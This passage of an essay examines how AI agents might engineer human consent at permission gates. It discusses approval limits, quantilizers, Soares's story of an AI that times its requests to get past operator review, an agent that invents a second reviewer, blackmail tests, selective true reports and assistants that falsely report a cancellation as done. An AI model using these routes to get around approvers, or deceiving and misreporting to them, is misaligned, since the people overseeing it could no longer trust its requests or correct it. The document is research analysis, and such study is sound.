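Listening to the agent works poorly because it would always add 20, so she can't believe an exact figure from it. At best, it can credibly tell her whether the right amount is below or above 10, and she then deletes 5 or 55. The limit of 80 works better and requires no discussion. The agent uses what it knows when the right amount is small, and the limit restricts it when the amount is large.

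This arrangement depends on the agent's preferences being fairly close to hers. If it wanted to delete 50 gigabytes too many, the best limit would be 50. The agent would then always delete exactly 50, whatever it knew.

She also has to keep to her rule. On a day when the right amount is 95, she must refuse to go above 80 even if the agent has excellent evidence, because once she makes exceptions for good arguments, the agent has a reason to produce arguments. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) analyse a principal who can only partly commit, and find that a simple threshold is still best when the principal's and agent's preferences differ only slightly. In their 2004 draft, the principal deals with a long series of short-lived agents, much like an approver who meets a new session of the same software every morning.

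The agent can still affect the quantity the rule measures, for example by splitting one large deletion over several days. It can also influence the limit if the approver relies on the agent's figures when she sets it.

Having someone else choose the tests also reduces the agent's control. In the example with seven software parts, the agent didn't know where a fault was, so testing four parts of its own choosing let through three-sevenths of unsafe updates. If it does know, it can avoid testing the faulty part every time, so passing four tests is no evidence that the update is safe. If someone else picks four parts at random, the share of unsafe updates that pass goes back to three-sevenths. To catch more, the approver also has to require more tests.

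An approver can also hear from a second agent whose job is to argue for refusal. Designers should reward this agent for finding facts that would change the approver's mind, rather than for predicting her answer. *MONA* describes an overseer who asks a prediction market whether a loan summary will lead to a high reward. The traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary, correctly predict a high reward and never mention what they noticed. Designers should also penalize the second agent for false alarms, because otherwise it has as much reason to engineer refusals as the first agent has to engineer consent.

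A waiting period works against tiredness and false urgency, since an approver who must wait overnight can't grant a request in a hurry at the end of the day. It does less against a selective report, because waiting doesn't supply the missing fact. Waiting also allows persuasion to fade, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured that fading over months, and few companies could wait that long to delete a database. Each day of waiting also delays good requests.

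The drawback of all these measures is that the less an agent's message can change the approver's answer, the less she can learn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any explanation she grants 60% of good requests and 10% of bad ones. With explanations, she grants 90% of the good ones and, if the agent is manipulative, 80% of the bad ones. Under a rule that halves the effect of explanations, she would grant 75% of good requests, and 45% of bad ones from a manipulative agent.

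Whether the rule is worth having depends on how common manipulation is and how much damage a bad approval does. If a bad approval does ten times the damage of refusing something good, she does better to ignore all explanations once more than about 4% of agents are manipulative. If the two mistakes do equal damage, the threshold is about 43%.

The tradeoff applies only to information that comes through the agent. If the request form automatically shows the audit from the company's calendar, the approver learns about it without giving the agent more influence. Someone who knows that audits matter has to build that connection.

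### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed weakening the search itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the quantilizer, with the example of a system that aims to make money on the stock market, even if doing so causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a set of ordinary actions, such as requests that trusted staff would write, and the probability of each. It ranks these requests by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the staff, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only requests the staff might write.

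The method guarantees a limit on expected harm without anyone listing the bad requests. It keeps only a share q of the original probability and scales it up to 1, so each request becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. Taylor also proved that no other rule can give a stronger guarantee if the designers know only a limit on the average harm of ordinary behaviour.

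Suppose 0.1% of ordinary requests are manipulative. Suppose also that the rest have chances of approval spread evenly between 20% and 40%.

| Share q | Most that could be manipulative | Chance of a yes for an honest pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 10% | almost 40% |
| 0.001 | 100% | none left to pick |

The last two columns assume the worst case, in which every manipulative request ranks at the top. This is likely at a permission gate, because manipulative requests win approval more often. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 therefore improves the honest requests by about one percentage point and makes manipulation ten times as common. The useful range for q seems to be around 0.1, where the agent does somewhat better than the staff and much worse than a maximiser.

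The guarantee weakens over a series of choices. If an agent quantilizes each of three messages separately with q = 0.1, a particular three-message campaign can become up to 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Quantilizing also doesn't help if honest requests almost never succeed, since the top share would then consist mostly of manipulative ones. The staff also have to be fairly honest to begin with. If 5% of their requests were manipulative, up to 50% of the agent's could be at q = 0.1.

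Designers could approximate a quantilizer by having a language model write ten requests and sending the best one, provided the model writes as trusted staff would. Training a system to behave this way throughout is harder, and a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls it an open problem.

The larger difficulty is that designers usually have only a model of ordinary behaviour, learned from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related method, used for most language models, in which developers train a model for reward but penalise it for straying too far from a base model that predicts human text. The paper argues that this penalty can fail even when the people whose behaviour the base model learned from are completely trustworthy.

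The agent in the AISI test invented a second reviewer. Suppose the staff would never do this. Because their behavior in an unfamiliar situation is uncertain, a careful model of them might still give the trick a probability of 0.1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then use the trick 10% of the time. The guarantee still holds relative to the model, since the increase is no more than a factor of 100, but relative to the real staff's probability of zero the increase is infinite.

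More data helps less than one might expect. All the evidence fits both the theory that the staff are honest and the theory that they are honest until some event that hasn't happened yet, such as the first office move, and then do whatever earns the most reward. A careful model has to give the second theory some weight, and how much depends on how simply the event and the goal can be described, not on the number of examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can switch to nearly reward-maximising behaviour after such an event while staying close to the base model. Simple new events become rarer as data accumulates, but extremely slowly.

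Their experiment shows a mild version of this. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher, earning reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. The experimenters limited how far the agent could depart from the base model over a whole conversation. Even the tighter limit they tested allowed the agent to do, almost every time, something the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. The agent used most of its allowance early to establish a pattern of saying nothing, and keeping to that pattern then used very little more. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations about 85% of the time.

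Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. The limit didn't become safer in longer conversations. Silence isn't a disaster, and they acknowledge the models were too weak to test the theory directly. They didn't test a quantilizer, but one that relies on a learned model has the same weakness.

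Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious model of the staff, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any theory that remains plausible. If the staff never invent reviewers under one plausible theory, the trick gets a probability of zero, and no amount of search can raise it. Where the theories disagree, the probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. They cite a proof that these questions become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model for a real system, and an agent that faces many new situations might spend much of its time asking. The person's answers would also shape the model of what staff do, so an agent that gained from a more permissive model would again have a reason to influence that person.

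## Agents that care whether consent is genuine

An agent might also refrain from engineering consent because it objects to doing so. The designs described so far restrict the agent's options, score or search, so an agent that would gain by getting around them has a reason to try. That reason disappears if the agent doesn't want consent it has engineered. But training might produce anything from an aversion to certain thoughts to a lasting wish for the approver to decide well, and agents with these different motives may act very differently when they have a lot to gain from a gated action.

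### The laboratory instructions

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argues in his 2023 essay *Deep Deceptiveness* that aversions to certain thoughts aren't enough to prevent deception. In his story, an AI designs a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its makers trained it not to deceive, and it developed internal mechanisms that cut off any thought leading toward deception.

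The AI has prepared a longer set of instructions than ever before. While checking its plan for flaws, it notices that longer instructions have brought disproportionately longer delays. The delays occur because the operators read long instructions and decide whether to discard them. The AI has no memory of the times they discarded instructions, because its makers left those out of its training. It sees only the delays, and it estimates a more than 1% chance that this set will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

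The AI can't think about how to avoid operator review, but it can investigate an unexplained delay. It finds that novel instructions also take longer, and that delays vary with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. Its reasoning then stalls because the next thoughts would be deceptive. So it tries a method that has worked on other hard problems. It redraws the problem as a network of points and weighted links, where the operators are points and the weights represent how carefully each one checks, and searches for a path to a goal. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first.

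This is a permission gate, and the AI gets through it by timing its request and preparing the approvers with easier requests. None of the instructions need to be false. The mechanisms never interfered because they had never had to recognise deception in a network diagram. Making them do so might have damaged the AI's ability to play strategy games or plan routes, which uses the same diagrams. The AI then notices that it already knew enough to solve the problem directly, and starts investigating why its thoughts stalled.

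Soares argues more generally that trainers can't remove deceptiveness by removing particular thoughts. Deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI with its current task, and a capable system is good at finding and using such facts. The habits that lead it to them, such as looking at a problem from another angle, also make it useful. Trainers lose little by punishing openly deceptive thoughts, but punishing those habits would cripple the system. Soares therefore thinks that good behaviour in an early system is weak evidence about a later one. He compares this to people who would refuse to stab 100 civilians but might drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands.

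He calls the story fanciful and expects a real system to have some other weakness. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI would use something as exotic as a network diagram when more mundane workarounds should be available. Soares agreed that the question was fair. The booking assistant that asked whether users really wanted to visit New York in this weather is a more mundane example, although nobody had trained it to object to anything.

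Soares sees two ways to keep an AI from deceiving its operators. Designers can ensure that deception wouldn't help the AI, so that however hard it thinks about doing so, it correctly concludes that it shouldn't. The robot in the off-switch game comes close to this when it is unsure what the person wants, because misleading her lowers its own expected score. Otherwise, designers can ensure that the AI never combines its habits in a way that reveals the advantage of deception. Soares thinks this would require understanding the AI's mind much better than people do when they simply penalise deception in training. Designers would probably need to approve the subjects it may think about, and have experts review every new combination of ideas that sharply raises its expected success.

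### An agent that works at being honest

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied that Soares's example was doomed from the start because the AI applies its intelligence to the bacterium and none of it to honesty. If the AI also had a comparably strong wish to be helpful and act with integrity, and endorsed that wish on reflection, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead the operators and for better ways to explain itself to them. If it discovered that small requests got through faster on a certain weekday, it would presumably ask the operators why.

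An agent that wants the approver to understand may also have a goal that competes with this wish. Byrnes points out that an agent whose score is log(A) + log(B) will probably divide its effort between A and B. Suppose an agent has ten hours to split between its task and helping the approver understand. If its score is the sum of the two results, and an hour on the task adds slightly more than an hour on explanation, it spends all ten on the task. If its score is the sum of their logarithms, it spends five hours on each. It still does so if it becomes ten times faster at the task, because the speedup adds the same amount to its score however it divides the time. So this agent doesn't neglect the approver as it becomes more capable. But its score must measure her understanding accurately, or it will spend those five hours improving something else.

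Byrnes suggests how training might produce the wish. After touching a hot stove, a person dislikes the thought of touching it again, and comes to dislike the thought of wanting to. Another participant objected that a hot stove is one simple thing, whereas deception takes many forms. Trainers can punish only the forms their detectors recognise, so the AI acquires a collection of narrow aversions. But "invent this technology" is a concrete goal that the AI can pursue by almost any path. The objector expects that an AI reflecting on its own mind would treat the aversions as obstacles to its goal rather than as clues to what its makers wanted.

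Byrnes agreed that punishing deception will probably not work, but saw no reason why the technological goal must always win. He also saw two weaknesses in his own suggestion. To the AI, being punished for deceiving people looks the same as being punished for getting caught. And if the AI finds the thought of deception unpleasant, it will also dislike checking its plans for deception and may avoid doing so, much as people avoid looking for evidence that they are wrong. He thought it might help to reward the AI for acting well instead.

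Someone else in the discussion suggested an aversion that also covers attempts to get around it. They imagined a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. A colleague proposes having a computer search for a plan and contractors carry it out, so that the owners do nothing wrong themselves. The owners recognise this as a way around their rules and refuse. A critic replied that an AI could recognise every such trick only if it used its full intelligence to uphold the rule, and that honesty would then already be one of its goals. The participants seem to agree that an agent with this goal wouldn't behave like the one in Soares's story. They disagree about whether anyone knows how to train it.

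### Motives about actions and motives about outcomes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that an AI can be safe without having exactly the right goals. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject options for seizing power or resisting correction. The most important motives for this are about the agent's own actions rather than their results. An agent with such a motive against lying checks whether each action involves lying, and refrains if it does. It isn't trying to minimise the total number of lies, even its own, so it might refuse to lie today even if that predictably leads it to tell five lies later.

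An agent with a motive about its own actions checks whether the message it is about to send would manipulate the approver. An agent with a motive about outcomes wants as few manipulated approvals as possible, so it might mislead one approver to get a more manipulative agent switched off. Byrnes makes a similar point about deception. He would welcome an AI that dislikes deceiving people, but would want to immediately shut down an AI that dislikes people being deceptive.

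Carlsmith concedes that useful agents must also pursue outcomes when told to, such as making money over several years, and that this puts pressure on any constraint. He calls this worry the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that sincerely won't lie may do something just as bad without lying, so exactly what counts as a lie becomes important. The classic argument for this worry applies even to an AI whose moral constraints match the best human ones.

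The worry is greatest when an AI has very many routes to what it wants, because plenty remain even after every route that involves lying is ruled out. Suppose an agent's objection to manipulation has a 90% chance of covering each persuasion route, independently of the others. The chance that it covers all of them is 73% with three routes, 12% with 20, and about 0.003% with 100. An objection too patchy to protect an approver who reads free-form requests could therefore work fairly well when requests must use a short fixed form. Carlsmith similarly expects safety to depend on both restrictions on an AI's options and the AI's motives, especially in systems of intermediate capability.

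One reader of his essay doubted that current training would instil such motives deeply. The reader thought that people follow norms largely because of how they want to see themselves, whereas training mostly rewards an AI for completing tasks. The AI would then put most of its effort into the task and treat the norm as an outer constraint.

### How much a constraint should weigh

Carlsmith's other main concern is that a constraint may weigh too little or too much. In the 100/60 example, the misleading request beats the plain one by 11 points, so an agent that subtracts more than that for misleading the approver will send the plain request. If the gated action were worth 1,000 points and the alternative still 60, the misleading request would lead by 371 points. A penalty between 11 and 371 points would therefore prevent the misleading request in the first case but not in the second, where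 the agent has more to gain from approval.

Making the objection absolute, so that no gain outweighs it, could backfire because almost any message has some chance of misleading someone. Carlsmith warns that an agent with an absolute rule against lying may become obsessed with minimising the probability that anything it does counts as a lie. At a gate, it might add qualifications forever or never ask. Carlsmith guesses that constraints should have a finite weight, strong enough to hold but not so strong that the agent is useless.

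Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a compromise in which the agent rounds its expected violations of a duty. It treats acts that round to the same number as equally acceptable and chooses between them by their value. If it rounds to the nearest 10%, a request with a 4% chance of manipulating the approver counts as zero. A request with a 12% chance counts as 10% and ranks below any that count as zero. This agent can keep working, but it will favour the most persuasive request whose risk is just under 5%. If it sends 50 requests a day at 4% each, it will manipulate the approver about twice a day. Barrington suggests finer rounding once an agent has taken some risk, which would help. He also acknowledges that such a system will be motivated to find loopholes in its duties, so designers must specify them precisely.

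*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rejects a single reward, and *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025) sets out an alternative with five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The agent may therefore never trade truthfulness for success at the task. A commenter objected that an agent with uncertain predictions would spend all its effort on its top priority. The reply was that the safety goals test only the agent's next step, and that waiting always passes the test for deference.

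The proposal also rules out true but misleading statements that affect a person's access to the off switch. It wouldn't normally cover a one-sided report about a database. The approach could extend to other things the agent must leave under human control, such as file permissions, but someone would have to define what counts as misleading there.

### Honesty and "schmonesty"

All these proposals rely on the agent's own idea of honesty or manipulation, which will probably differ from ours. To examine how much this matters, Carlsmith compares an AI that is safe because it is motivated to be honest with one that is motivated to be "schmonest". The second AI behaves the same way throughout training, without any pretence, but schmonesty differs from honesty in some other cases. He argues that this AI isn't necessarily unsafe, because the two ideas may still agree in the situations that matter.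 Similarly, we can trust two honest people in an unusual situation even if they disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases.

He adds that errors matter less when judging actions than when maximising. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can sort photographs well enough, but it might produce something very strange if asked for the most cat-like image possible. An honest person rules out dishonest options, then chooses among the rest on other grounds. Carlsmith hopes that an AI could treat consent to its own correction in the same way.

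But in a footnote he concedes that imperfect concepts are a serious problem when designers rely on them to restrain an agent's pursuit of some other goal. A permission gate is often such a case. An imperfect standard for manipulation can be adequate for an agent that writes requests naturally but nearly worthless for one that searches hard for approval. Suppose 10% of the requests an agent could write are manipulative, and its own standard catches 95% of these. If the agent writes one request at a time and sends each one that passes, about one in 180 of the requests it sends is manipulative. If it writes ten and sends the most persuasive one that passes, and manipulative requests persuade best, the share rises to 5%. With 1,000 drafts, it is over 99%.

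Carlsmith is less worried if the agent's imperfect concept is of instruction-following as a whole, and the agent pursues the task only because someone told it to. An error in the concept would weaken its pursuit of the task too, and the agent might become useless before it became dangerous. An agent that wants the database deleted only because the approver asked for tidier storage has less reason to work around her than one that wants deletions for their own sake.

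### Three agents with the same report

Suppose the coding agent has drafted its true but one-sided report on the unused database, leaving out the March audit. What happens next depends on the agent's motive and on whether it knows about the audit.

| Agent's motive | It knows about the audit | It hasn't checked for audits |
|---|---|---|
| It must not lie | It can send the report as it is | It can send the report as it is |
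| It must not manipulate | It adds the audit, if it counts omission as manipulation | It has little reason to check |
| It wants the approver to decide well | It puts the audit first and may advise against deletion | It checks, if the answer might matter to her |

An agent that must not lie can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, keeping confidences and finishing a task, records models reasoning this way. In the reported exchanges, agents were dividing work with colleagues while withholding a private reason for their preference. One reasoned, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." Protecting a colleague's confidence may be a good reason to be selective, but the same reasoning would justify leaving out the audit.

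An agent that must not manipulate does better if it counts omission as manipulation. But unless its standard also covers burying a fact, it can still mention the audit in the fortieth line of the report, or word it so that it sounds trivial. A duty not to manipulate restricts what the agent says but doesn't require it to find anything out. An agent that hasn't looked at the company's calendar isn't hiding anything, so it may learn not to look.

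Only the agent that wants the approver to decide well has a reason to search for facts that would make her refuse. Like the robot in the off-switch game, it gains nothing if she approves a bad deletion. But it is still motivated by an outcome, which brings the dangers that Carlsmith describes. Once it is sure that deletion is right, it has a reason to hide the audit from her for her own good. It might also manipulate her today to make her a better judge next month.

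A combination seems safer than any of the three alone. The agent would want her to decide well, but it would also refuse, as a rule for its own conduct, to pursue that goal through any message she would object to if she knew why it was written that way. Wanting her to decide well would lead the agent to check the calendar, and the refusal would limit how it used what it found. Both would have to come from training and hold up despite the problems of weight and imperfect concepts.

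### How far trained honesty carries over

Soares expects trained honesty to be shallow, and some evidence supports him. Anthropic tested Claude in scenarios where it could blackmail someone. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced the blackmail but didn't improve the model's results on a separate held-out assessment. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

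Other training methods generalised much better. Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This training improved behaviour even though the material looked nothing like the tests. Including ethical reasoning in the training responses also helped. It reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, whereas the same responses without the reasoning reduced it to 15%, according to company figures summarised in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*.

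In another set of training examples, users described a difficult ethical situation and the model advised them. According to the same summary, 3 million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or part of a word) improved the model's behavior as much as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test scenarios. Learning to advise other people also changed how the model acted when it was tempted itself.

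Anthropic has also tried teaching a model its guidelines, and the reasons for them, before training it on examples of good behaviour. It did this because examples alone don't determine which general principle the model should learn, which is the problem with Armstrong's learned patches. An agent that had read why hiding the audit is wrong would at least have a reason to prefer "don't engineer consent" to "don't get noticed".

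These results favour Byrnes's view that training can instil something broader than a set of aversions. But they are a developer's reports on its own models, and they measure blackmail and general conduct rather than one-sided requests. They also do not show that the values would hold under heavy pressure to finish a task. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented a second reviewer during AISI's test, although it may not have had this training.

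Narrow training can also make a model behave worse in general. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises two findings. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from none. Hu and colleagues found that making as little as 1% of the training data misaligned could reduce honest behaviour by more than 20%. So if trainers accidentally reward an agent for slanted requests at one gate, it may also become less honest elsewhere.

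Honesty after the fact may be easier to instil. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit their own mistakes, and the models became more likely to disclose hidden objectives in very different situations. Before deciding, an approver could ask the agent whether it has left out anything that might change her mind. The researchers caution that the hidden objectives came from instructions in the prompt, and that the models had only weak incentives to conceal them. A model that acquired an objective in training might pursue it without being able to describe it.

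### Whether agents take no for an answer

An agent that cares about genuine consent must also recognise a refusal. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, agents had to cancel subscriptions while the company's website offered discounts or a pause instead. The models didn't treat an instruction to cancel as a refusal of these offers unless the user had ruled them out in advance. The agent failed to cancel in 440 of the obstructed attempts, and in 184 of these it told the user it had succeeded. One very small model accounted for 108 of the 184, and some of the false reports may have been due to confusion rather than deceit. Instructions to ask the user when unsure made little difference, changing the number of questions by at most 0.3 per attempt.

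Respect for refusal also varies between models in ways that capability doesn't explain. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their search tool couldn't answer. When the tool reported this instead of returning irrelevant passages, three models declined to answer 84% of the time on average, up from 24%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 went only from 1.4% to 3.2%, though a direct instruction in the prompt raised this to 17.3%. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded it for answering "unknown", declined less than 1% of the time. A search tool has no authority to forbid anything, so these models might still accept a refusal from a person, but a model that was never rewarded for accepting a refusal may not have learned to.

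An agent that accepts a refusal also has to remember it in the right form. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the software behind AI companions and assistants and finds that the same refusal can lead to a short pause before the agent tries again or a lasting change in what it suggests. In one assistant, Leon, a model first judges whether the user's reply was a refusal, so it could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or fail to recognize it as one. Another system stores the refusal as a note about how close the agent and the user are. The researchers found no code that would show the user this note, although it may keep affecting how the agent treats her.
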